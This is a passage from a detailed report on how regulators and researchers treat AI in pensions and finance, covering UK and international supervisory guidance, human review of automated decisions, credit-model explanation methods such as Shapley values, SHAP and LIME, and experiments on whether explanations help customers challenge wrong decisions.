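The Society's survey is much weaker than its advice. According to CFI.co, only 26 of the Society's 88 corporate members answered in 2026, compared with 32 the year before. All 26 used AI, but firms with something to report were probably keener to reply. If none of the other 62 used AI, the share among all members would be 30%, though that is very unlikely. The Pensions Regulator nevertheless cited the survey in its plan as suggesting universal use. *AI in pensions* (Sibthorpe, 2026) quotes the survey's finding that 69% of respondents, or about 18 firms, expect to use AI in up to half of their services. A better guide to trustees themselves is an Aon survey of 61 British defined benefit schemes, in which 76% reported some use of AI by trustees.

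Firms have mostly welcomed the regulator's approach. The consultancy Hymans Robertson supported the principles in the May plan, according to Actuarial Post's *Comments on TPRs report on use of AI in workplace pensions*. In October the Society's Matthew Giles praised the guidance for building on existing duties and avoiding "unnecessary new requirements", Actuarial Post reported. Aon's Paul McGlone expected most boards to find it hard to influence practice quickly, and Oliver Topping of the law firm Sackers thought some would need an AI policy. All of these firms advise or serve schemes and have an obvious interest in flexible guidance, while scheme members might have asked for something firmer.

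### What the Financial Conduct Authority expects

The FCA supervises the insurers and other providers that run personal pensions, so two people with identical pots can have different supervisors, depending on whether their employer chose a trust or a contract with a provider. Like the Pensions Regulator, the FCA applies general rules to AI.

The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must communicate in a way customers can understand, support them properly and check what results customers are getting. If an insurer's software delays every withdrawal requested by someone acting for a relative with dementia, the insurer should find that pattern in its own data without waiting for complaints. Customers can't sue a firm for breaching the Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order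 compensation.

The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally responsible for parts of a firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the FCA can act against that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime doesn't cover the trustees of workplace schemes, who normally answer for decisions as a board.

It isn't clear what steps are reasonable when a model's behaviour changes after approval. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Mills Review, reports that stakeholders want clearer guidance on this. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance on managers' accountability for AI by the end of the year. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026, updated 1 December), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement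 drawn from its supervision and its schemes for testing AI. These examples are not rules, so a manager who copies another firm's good practice may still have to show that it was suitable for their own firm's system.

The Mills Review, which the FCA published on 6 July, proposes a scale of AI autonomy. At the lower end, the person is an "Operator" who uses AI as a tool on demand. As autonomy increases, the person collaborates with the AI and consults it, then becomes an "Approver", and finally an "Observer" who monitors outcomes while the AI acts within boundaries. For a pension withdrawal, an Operator might ask the software to summarise the file, an Approver would confirm each payment, and an Observer would look at the week's totals.

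Freshfields reports that most early uses in retail finance are still near the Operator end. The Review expects firms to allow more autonomy for routine, easily reversed tasks and to keep stronger human controls on those that matter most to customers. By that reasoning, an administrator could let AI answer questions about office hours unaided, but should approve every transfer. The Review also questions whether reviewers can really challenge the AI's output without the right information and the means to interrogate it.

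Uncertain liability can also lead firms to keep people involved in transactions. The Review predicts that a firm will demand human confirmation at every step of a transaction if it can't establish who is responsible for an outside agent's mistakes. Confirmation helps the firm prove that somebody authorised the payment, but it doesn't necessarily make the payment more likely to be right.

The Review makes recommendations to the FCA's board and does not bind firms. It found the existing framework a strong foundation and did not recommend AI-specific regulation.

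### Insurers, banks and the limits of explanation

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. The opinion covers insurers and insurance intermediaries, but not occupational pension funds. It advises national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, such as those used to handle claims or detect fraud. EIOPA expects record-keeping, human oversight and explanations suited to the audience, all in proportion to the risk. It accepts that insurers may need other safeguards when they can't fully explain a model.

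An insurer that uses AI to check annuity payments for fraud has specific advice to follow, but a company pension fund that does the same has none. The AI Act probably doesn't treat occupational pension decisions as high-risk either. European pension funds therefore rely mainly on the GDPR and general rules about governance and digital security.

Bank supervisors have managed model risk for longer. This is the danger that a bank will lose money or harm customers because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. American guidance from 2011 asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers check its logic and compare its predictions with what happened. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators amended the guidance to clarify that it "does not apply to generative or agentic AI", according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). The guidance still covers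 a conventional credit-scoring model, but not an AI agent that collects an applicant's documents and releases the loan. This exclusion doesn't permit banks to leave agents unchecked. One of the three regulators still wants human oversight "embedded in workflows", and all three are preparing to ask for views on managing the risks of AI models.

The Bank of England's 2023 principles for banks apply to any technology and deliberately include factors relevant to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Several participants in the Bank's roundtables called the principles pragmatic. But several also thought that the usual way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not work for increasingly complex AI.

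A 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) suggested that supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performed better and the bank had adequate safeguards. The BIS, which serves central banks, is also developing Project Noor with the FCA and authorities in Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes it as a prototype for examining the AI models that banks use. Supervisors could see which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive it was to changes in them, so they would no longer depend on the bank's explanation.

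The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, makes non-binding recommendations. It advises firms that limited explainability may be acceptable in fraud detection, where a complex model can predict much better, but that credit and insurance underwriting may need more explainability. Pension fraud checks are hard to classify this way because they are fraud detection, but a false alarm can stop someone's income.

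### Is a human in the loop a real safeguard?

In May 2026 officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) argued that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). Another edition of the article names Iosco, the international body for securities regulators, instead of the FSB.

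The officials have a point about which errors a reviewer can see. Someone who approves 300 AI-drafted pension statements a day may spot a misspelt name but is unlikely to notice that all 300 use last year's inflation figure. A manager responsible for the whole process would be more likely to check the figure at its source. Speed also makes individual review harder. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting of industry and academic experts, where one member thought that errors might become difficult to detect as firms adopt more AI. Firms might then have to monitor a system's components in real time, rather than its outputs. According to Shaping Tomorrow, some of Iosco's members are already experimenting with AI that oversees other AI.

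People who defend individual review worry that a process can perform well overall and still fail a member whose circumstances are missing from the data. A manager sees that 99.5% of payments went out correctly, while a reviewer who opens the file may find a letter from a hospice explaining why the form was late. Accountability also applies mostly after the harm, and fining an executive does not restore a stolen pension.

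Under data protection law, the right to human intervention applies to the individual decision, so a firm can't refuse it on the grounds that a manager is accountable for the process. CFI.co explains that the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful human involvement require a review of every decision while it can still be changed, because spot checks leave the other decisions unreviewed.

The FSB's June consultation still suggested that human approval of every decision might be appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed, such as for a health insurance claim. It also advised firms to investigate when people consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changes. The Bank of England's minutes for June record that a workshop on explainability likewise listed a human in the loop among the features that can help.

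The dispute is partly about different kinds of work. A bank that uses AI to summarise thousands of documents can't sensibly have someone check every sentence, and a poor summary may do little harm. A decision on an ill-health claim has a large effect on one person, and a scheme may receive only a few dozen claims a year. For benefit calculations, testing the process will probably find more errors than checking each result, but a scheme needs to do both for ill-health claims and transfers.

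### A trustee board with a model it cannot inspect

Suppose a large scheme's administrator buys a model that scores transfer requests for signs of a scam. The vendor won't reveal what the model takes into account. Staff see a score from 0 to 100 and release every transfer below 60, which comes to 2,000 transfers a year.

The board could make one trustee accountable for the process or have an administrator approve each transfer, but neither measure would help much without better information. The accountable trustee would know no more about the model than the others, and an administrator who sees only the score has no reason to disagree with it.

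The reviewer doesn't have to understand the model to judge a transfer, though. She can check the receiving scheme against the official register, read the member's answers and phone him. If she decides from that evidence, the trustees can give him honest reasons even though they can't explain the score. They can only guess at the reasons if she just follows the score.

When a firm can't get enough information about a model from its vendor, the FSB recommends "compensating controls". The firm can test the model more before use, start with less important tasks, have people supervise it more closely, and ask the vendor for warranties and indemnities. An indemnity would help a pension scheme recover money after a member's loss, but it wouldn't prevent the loss. If the risk from poor explainability is still too high, the FSB advises firms to consider a more explainable model, or no AI at all, even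 if that means worse performance.

The board can test the model from the outside, but this has limits. Say it investigates a random sample of 300 transfers that scored below 60 and finds no scams. If 1% of such transfers were scams, the chance of finding none would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The board can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is far below. At 1%, 20 members a year would still lose their savings.

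The test result also applies only to the version of the model that the board tested. Members of the Bank of England's consortium noted that vendors often change their models at short notice and that firms have limited control over this. The board therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of each update and time to repeat the test. The vendor's own assurances can't replace the test, though most financial firms rely on them for systems they buy.

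If the vendor refuses, the board can still use the score to decide which transfers staff should examine first, as long as a person decides every case from the evidence. At 20 minutes a case and £30 an hour, reviewing 2,000 transfers a year would cost £20,000. The reviews would pay for themselves if they stopped one £60,000 scam every three years.

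## How is a reason computed from a model, and is it the true reason?

A lender that runs its own credit model can change one input at a time and see how the score changes. Most methods for computing a local explanation, an account of why a model gave this output for this person, do this systematically. Trustees who cannot inspect a vendor's scam-detection model can only guess why a transfer scored 70. The methods can be applied to many kinds of model, but the evidence from finance comes mainly from credit, so their value for pensions has to be inferred.

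### Reading reasons off a scorecard

The traditional credit scorecard needs no such method. It gives an applicant points for each characteristic, such as missed payments or length of credit history, and adds them up, so anyone can see the reasons in the arithmetic. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how the lender sets the points by comparing how common a category is among past borrowers who defaulted and among those who repaid. If 30% of defaulters and 10% of those who repaid had used over 80% of their card limit, the ratio is 3, and the category's "weight of evidence" is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A regression then multiplies these weights by coefficients that allow for the other characteristics on the scorecard.

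Suppose the pass mark is 135 and an applicant scores 110. The lender compares her points with the average for people who only just passed:

| Characteristic | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use: 85% of her limit | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Credit history: 2 years | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Missed payments: none | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| Total | 110 | 140 | −30 |

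Her main reasons are card use, then length of history. American lenders may base their refusal notices on this comparison or on one with the average of all applicants.

The same subtraction works for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, even if the contributions follow complicated curves. But it stops working once characteristics interact, as Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo point out in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022).

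### When two factors work together

Suppose a more flexible model estimates the risk of default as follows:

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Low card use | 5% | 7% |
| High card use | 8% | 20% |

An applicant with high card use and a short history has a 20% risk, 15 percentage points more than an applicant with neither. High card use alone adds 3 points and a short history alone adds 2. The other 10 points arise only when both are present, so there is no obvious way to attribute them to one factor.

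A common solution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the gains from a joint effort among the players. Applied to a model, a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which features can be added. Here there are two orders:

- Add high card use first, and the risk rises from 5% to 8%. Adding the short history then raises it to 20%. Card use contributes 3 points and history 12.
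- Add the short history first, and the risk rises from 5% to 7%. Adding high card use then raises it to 20%. History contributes 2 points and card use 13.

Card use therefore gets (3 + 13) ÷ 2 = 8 points and history gets (12 + 2) ÷ 2 = 7, which together make up the 15. For n features, the value of feature k is:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out k. |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features take the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before k. With two features, both fractions are ½.

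Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets several reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the total. The division is still a convention for splitting a joint effect. In this model, high card use adds either 3 or 13 points to a person's risk, so its 8-point share is not the amount it would add for anyone.

Lenders usually calculate in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. In this example, that changes the size of each factor's contribution, but card use still contributes the most.

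The number of calculations doubles with each feature, from 4 for two features to 8 for three and more than a million for 20. Most people use SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values or use shortcuts for particular types of model. SHAP usually starts from the model's average output. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, one refused applicant had a risk score of 0.68, compared with an average of 0.3. The SHAP chart showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the score from that average.

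### Compared with whom?

The 8 and 7 points come from comparing the applicant with someone who has low card use and a long history. Suppose the lender instead compares her with an approved applicant who has a risk of 7% and an equally short history. The gap is now 13 points, and card use accounts for all of it because the two applicants don't differ in history. Both calculations are correct, but they use different comparisons, and the applicant will not know which one the lender used unless it tells her.

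Sudjianto and Burakov tested how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal. In each of five runs, they simulated 300,000 credit records and trained a gradient-boosting model, with a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20%. They then computed Shapley values for 400 refused applicants per run, comparing each applicant with two groups of 50 people who had narrowly passed. One group was a random sample, and the other contained the people whom the model's decision trees sorted most like the refused applicant. Switching between the groups changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Rebuilding the model with different software while keeping the same comparison group changed it for only about 3–6%.

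One refused applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a card limit of about $31,000. The contributions below are in log-odds, and the total gap was about 1.75 in both cases.

| | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Average card use in the group | 53% | 27% |
| Share of the group with a payment 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of card use | −0.07 | 1.14 |
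| Contribution of missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |

Missed payments were the main reason in one comparison and card use in the other, and the lender could have defended either. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the shift was unusually large, and the records were artificial, so the 32% may not hold for a real lender. But a lender can't know how many of its stated reasons depend on its comparison group until it tries a second one.

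### What would have changed the outcome?

A counterfactual explanation describes a difference that would have changed the outcome. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 10%. The applicant with high card use and a short history has a risk of 20%. Low card use alone would have reduced the risk to 7%, and a longer history alone would have reduced it to 8%, so either change would have prevented the refusal.

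The lender can state this without mathematics, for example, "We would have approved your application if you had been using less of your card limit." The EU's top court suggested something similar in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

The lender still has to choose between two true statements. The applicant can pay off a card in months, but she can only lengthen her credit history by waiting. Nair and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest change among the things a person can most easily alter. They also warn that the line between approval and refusal is an estimate. Someone who makes only the smallest change may find that the lender has since updated its model and the line has moved.

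Sometimes no single change would reverse a refusal. If either of two factors alone raised the risk to 20%, an applicant with both would gain nothing by fixing only one. Software that tried one change at a time would find no reason for the refusal, although either factor alone was enough to cause it.

### Approximating the model near one person

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates the complicated model with a simple one for people like the applicant. It makes thousands of altered copies of her record and runs the complicated model on each. It then fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies most like the original, and reports the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

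Suppose the closest copies of the applicant with a 20% risk each change one factor. The formula that fits them is:

risk = −5% + 13 points for high card use + 12 points for a short history

This matches the model's 20%, 8% and 7%. But it gives someone with neither factor an impossible risk of −5%, while the model gives 5%. Nair and colleagues therefore argue that LIME is unsuitable for explaining a refusal when the refused applicant is far from the approved one and a straight line fits poorly between them.

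Because the copies are random, two runs can also produce different explanations for the same person. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that SHAP was more stable than LIME on artificial data. However, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found LIME the most stable of six methods on a set of German credit records. A lender would have to repeat the calculation on its own data to find out which method is most stable there.

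### How a computed reason can mislead

Features that carry the same information can hide an important reason. Suppose missed payments add 6 points to an applicant's risk and card use adds 4. If the file records missed payments in two identical fields, and the model uses both, each field gets 3 points and card use becomes the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov deal with this by grouping related fields, so that card balance, card limit and the share of the limit used count as one item. The group's Shapley value doesn't determine which of the three to name in the letter, so the lender must decide.

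Related features cause another problem when software changes one without the other. An altered copy of a record might show a card balance of zero and 85% of the limit in use. No real borrower could have both, so the model learned nothing about such cases from past loans. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites research showing that Shapley values become inaccurate when the method treats related features as independent.

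A dishonest lender can exploit those impossible records by applying a discriminatory model to real applicants and a harmless one to any record that looks artificial. An auditor using SHAP or LIME would then mostly be testing the harmless model. The same paper cites a demonstration that this can make a biased model's SHAP and LIME explanations look innocent. A lender can also mislead people without changing the model, by trying several comparison groups and reporting whichever reason is least awkward.

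Different methods often disagree even when everyone is honest. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on credit data. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but only one of their top three. Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.43 for the eight shared features, but with so few features this could easily be chance. LIME ranked owning a home outright first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. These rankings describe the model as a whole, so they don't show how often two methods would give the same applicant different reasons. The order still matters because American refusal notices rarely give more than four reasons.

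SHAP rankings seem to be least reliable for features of middling importance. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared rankings across several models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest features kept similar ranks, while the ranks of those in between varied a lot, and the paper advises caution about using them in refusal notices. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the models, since two models can be equally accurate and still rely on different features. A refused applicant is entitled to reasons based on the model used in her case, even if another model would have produced different ones.

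Reasons can also go out of date. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, retrained a credit model each year on data labelled 2015 to 2024. Its accuracy barely changed, but Kendall's tau between one year's SHAP ranking and the next ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. Income and employment mattered more in the recession years. This is weak evidence, because at least part of the data was simulated. If the model has changed, its reasons ought to change too. But a lender that keeps comparing applicants with an old sample of customers, or uses last year's list of reasons for this year's model, could give outdated reasons without noticing, because the predictions are still good.

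### Why tests of faithfulness conflict

It would help to have a test that shows whether an explanation is true to the model. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and they have proposed many tests for it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three well-known ones can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

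- Infidelity measures how badly the explanation's numbers predict the change in the score when someone alters the features.
- Sufficiency measures how much of the score disappears when the model receives only the features the explanation picks out.
- Comprehensiveness measures how much of the score disappears when someone removes those features.

Their proof uses a made-up model with four features and a score of 20. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They then compare three explanations that each rank a different pair of features highest.

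| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation performs best on one test. The example shows that such conflicts can occur, but not how common they are in real lending, because the paper is conceptual and uses no loan data.

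Shanklin and colleagues compared eight existing tests of whether an explanation is faithful by rewriting them in a common mathematical form, and concluded that they check different claims. One claim is that certain features were enough to produce the score, and another is that the score depended on those features. Both sound like accounts of why the model refused someone, yet one can be true when the other is false. A vendor's assurance that its explanations are "faithful" therefore means little until the vendor says which claim it tested. Better measurement won't remove this conflict, so someone has to decide what the explanation is for.

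They then applied this to American refusal notices and the Wells Fargo method, which names the factors with the largest Shapley values. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so they favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the pass mark. Nair and colleagues' worked example instead compared the applicant with a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each characteristic.

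How to treat interactions is harder to settle. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. High card use and a short history together add 4 to her log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between card use and history, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Correcting the card-use figure alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the listed problems. If that figure is a mistake in her file, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

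This is a serious weakness if the purpose of explaining a decision is to help people find errors. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve the problem in this case but fail where either of two factors is enough to trigger the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule. A lender could reduce the problem by sending the applicant all the data the model used as well as the main reasons, so she can check entries the ranking left out.

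### Language models as explainers

Most people find a list of Shapley values hard to read, and financial firms are experimenting with language models that turn such lists into plain English. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) warn in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that these explanations can sound right without matching the logic of the model being explained.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested this with 39,239 loans from the American online lender LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression and a gradient-boosting model to predict default from 24 features. For each borrower, they ranked the features using coefficients for the regression and SHAP for the gradient-boosting model. Then they gave three language models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) 500 test cases, divided equally between correct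 and incorrect predictions of default and repayment.

When the language models received the ranking and only had to reproduce it, they made one mistake in 3,000 outputs. Claude wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "2 Years".

In the harder task, the language models received the borrower's data and predicted risk but no ranking, and had to name the four most important features. On average they got 6–23% of the four right, depending on the language model and the credit model. Picking four of the 24 features at random would get about 17% right. Some results were well below that, which suggests that the language models were choosing factors that usually matter in lending, regardless of which ones the credit model had used. With two worked examples in the prompt, the averages rose to 18–52%.

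All three are older language models, and newer ones may do better. But even a more capable model's explanations would still be partly guesswork, because the borrower's data and the final risk don't contain enough information to work out how a particular credit model weighs its inputs. The language model would need to run the credit model or receive the computed contributions. The SHAP ranking used as the benchmark also has all the weaknesses described above, so a low match with it doesn't always mean the language model is wrong.

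The near-perfect result in the copying task is weak evidence that language models can write accurate letters to customers. The models returned only a list of feature names, so they had no sentences in which to get the direction of an effect wrong or invent a cause. A firm that wants to use a language model for these letters should compute the reasons first, have the model put them into words, and check the finished letter against the computed reasons.

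### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

A lender can avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. Scorecards, short decision trees and lists of rules are the traditional choices. A newer choice is the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so its explanation of a prediction is exact (*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025)).

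Readable models can also include terms for pairs of features. For the applicant with a 20% risk, such a model could start at 5% and add 3 points for high card use, 2 for a short history and 10 for having both. The lender could then tell her that the combination was the main reason, without using a formula to split those 10 points between the two features. With hundreds of pairs, though, the model would no longer be readable.

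The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less well, and credit data supports this when the readable model is a simple one. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many small models, consistently gained 3–5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid, so the ensembles ordered three to five more of every hundred such pairs correctly. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which gradient boosting and random forests, both types of ensemble, consistently beat the other models.

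The gap was larger in the LendingClub experiment. At the most favourable cut-off, the gradient-boosting model would refuse a percentage of defaulters 40 points higher than the percentage of good borrowers it would refuse. For the logistic regression, the difference was 29 points. A gap of that size could matter to borrowers as well as the lender, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid.

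These results support a trade-off between ensembles and simple scorecards, but leave open whether the best readable models are less accurate than ensembles. The LendingClub experiment compared gradient boosting with a plain logistic regression, which cannot capture interactions unless someone adds them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes explainable boosting machines as about as accurate as leading black-box models, though that is a general claim and not a result from credit. Evite and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which some readable financial models lost little performance, but it measured risk and return, not the prediction of default. A lender can compare the best readable models with ensembles at little expense by training both on its own past loans.

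The finance industry probably won't accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for transparency. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals, who treated accuracy and legal compliance as preconditions and regarded a system without them as a liability, however transparent it was.

Pension schemes would probably lose less accuracy by using a simple model. A complex model needs many past cases to learn interactions reliably, and a scheme that decides a few dozen ill-health claims a year would take centuries to collect as many cases as the LendingClub file contains. For such claims, a short list of readable rules may well predict as accurately as any other model.

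### What a pension explanation needs

Most pension outcomes come from fixed rules, and feature contributions explain those badly even when they are perfectly accurate. Suppose a scheme pays one-sixtieth of final salary for each year of service. A member retires on £36,000 and the administrator's records show 26 years, so her pension is £15,600 a year. The average member has a salary of £30,000 and 30 years' service, which gives £15,000. The Shapley values of her pension against that average are:

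- salary: +£2,800
- service: −£2,200

The two figures add up to the £600 difference and describe the calculator exactly, but they are almost useless to her. They compare her with the average member, which she didn't ask about, and they wouldn't help her notice that the administrator has lost her first two years of service. With 28 years her pension would be £16,800, so the mistake costs her £1,200 a year.

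She needs three things that a list of features does not provide. One is the scheme rule in the version that applied to her, including what counts as "final salary" and any reduction for early payment. Another is her own record, with the dates she joined and left, any breaks, and the salary figure with the period it covers. She also needs to see the calculation:

£36,000 × 26 ÷ 60 = £15,600

With all three, she can check each step herself. If the dates and salary are correct, she can ask whether the administrator has applied the right rule. A counterfactual sentence, such as "Each extra year of service adds £600 a year", would also help her see what a missing year is worth and decide whether to search for old payslips.

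When a learned model helps decide an ill-health claim, its features matter more, but they are still not a reason under the scheme's rules. Suppose the rule requires that a member be permanently unable to do her job, and the model's largest contributions come from her age and her 74 days of sick leave. These may explain the score accurately, but they don't show that she can return to work, and the rule doesn't mention either of them. The decision letter has to explain how the medical evidence bears on whether she is permanently unable to do her job.

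The contributions would be more useful to the trustees than to the member. If they show that her postcode lowered the score, the trustees learn that the model relies on something they would have to ignore if they decided the claim themselves. They can then disregard the score for her claim and check whether postcode affected earlier claims.

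## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Once a scheme has computed the reasons for a decision, it can show them to the member, to the administrator who reviews her claim, and to the auditor who checks the software. The member wants to know whether the decision is wrong and how to challenge it. If it is right, she may want to know what to do next, such as getting a specialist's report or working another year. The administrator needs to know when to follow the software and when to overrule it. The auditor, or a supervisor, looks for faults that affect many people, such as a fraud model that penalises certain postcodes.

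Researchers have run experiments on customers and reviewers, mostly with loans, but there is very little research on auditors. *Quel degré de contrôle* (Bertrand, 2023), a talk at a French seminar on AI and finance, treated explanations for customers separately from those for regulators and internal auditors. It described a study of people who audit anti-money-laundering models, but gave only the study's aims.

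### Can customers spot a wrong decision?

The largest experiment, reported in the FCA research note *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), involved 8,860 UK adults from an online panel. Each participant imagined being the applicant in five made-up credit applications. For each one, they saw the applicant's true details, the lender's decision and an explanation, then chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. They earned money for each right answer.

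Two of the decisions were correct and three were wrong refusals. In the first, the lender's data included a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In the second, the algorithm refused someone who earned £180,000 because of debt collection accounts alone. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of four explanations:

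- **All data:** everything the algorithm could have used, with its source and the average for past applicants
- **Factors:** only what the algorithm did use, with the importance of each factor and whether it helped or hurt
- **Factors and data:** the factors, plus their sources and averages
- **Factors, data and rule:** the same, plus the exact rule, such as "if X is greater than Y, accept"

| | All data | Factors | Factors and data | Factors, data and rule |
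|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Right answers over all five cases | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

In every group, more than 90% of people accepted the two correct decisions, so they weren't challenging everything. A list of factors, which is roughly what an American refusal notice contains, made people slightly better at noticing wrong data but clearly worse at noticing bad logic. Adding the exact rule made them even worse at this.

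Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons. A wrong entry may be easier to see in a shorter list, and people shown the algorithm's logic may check whether it was followed without asking whether it makes sense. The experiment was not designed to test either idea.

The groups that saw the factors felt more confident even though they did worse overall. They were also 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to identify the algorithm's most important factor, so people can understand a model better and still fail to see that it is wrong.

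The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of errors. Two of the three wrong refusals came from bad logic, and if all three had come from wrong data, the list of factors would have done slightly better than the full data. The researchers also counted a refusal as wrong when it didn't match their own prediction of missed payments. Some participants may have reasonably thought that a lender is entitled to refuse anyone with debts in collection. Because everyone received some explanation, the experiment can't show whether any of the four types is better than none.

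The refusal based on wrong data most resembles a pension error such as a missing year of service. Over 90% of people noticed the mistake, which is encouraging, but they had the true facts in front of them, whereas a 64-year-old member has to remember, or prove, when she joined the scheme in 1989.

The finding about rules may also apply to pensions. Mr Allen's trustee wrongly treated 40 years' service as a requirement. A member who reads about such a threshold in a letter will probably count his years of service, and may never ask where the threshold came from.

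### Do reasons change how people invest for retirement?

The experiment closest to pensions concerns advice, which members are free to ignore. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with defined contribution pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products. Each person then saw an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by AI and could revise their own. Half also received a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Each participant's bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

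The share of the difference between the two recommendations that showed up in people's final portfolios was 32% without reasons and 41% with them. This increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179), but the study was too small to rule out a real effect. Its standard errors are consistent with reasons changing the share by anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 22.

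A larger effect wouldn't necessarily have helped the participants, because neither portfolio was clearly better. Fewer mistaken beliefs would be a better sign of success. After the task, 27% of participants thought their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, and only 3% were right. A direct comparison of the two portfolios' risk and return might have corrected them, but the paragraph only described the general logic of the recommendation.

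In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) tested explanations on customers investing their own money. A French robo-adviser gave each customer a risk score and a matching portfolio for an *assurance-vie*, a tax-favoured savings contract. For about half of the 4,645 contracts, the customer also saw a chart of the main factors behind the score. Customers accepted the recommended risk level in 55.3% of cases with the chart and 54.6% without it. Given the sample size, an effect of more than about four points is unlikely.

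This is good evidence that the chart didn't make people follow the advice, but the chart was a rather weak explanation. It described the typical customer with the same score and didn't show how the customer's own answers had produced that score. The analysis also included only people who signed a contract, so it can't show whether the chart made people more or less likely to sign.

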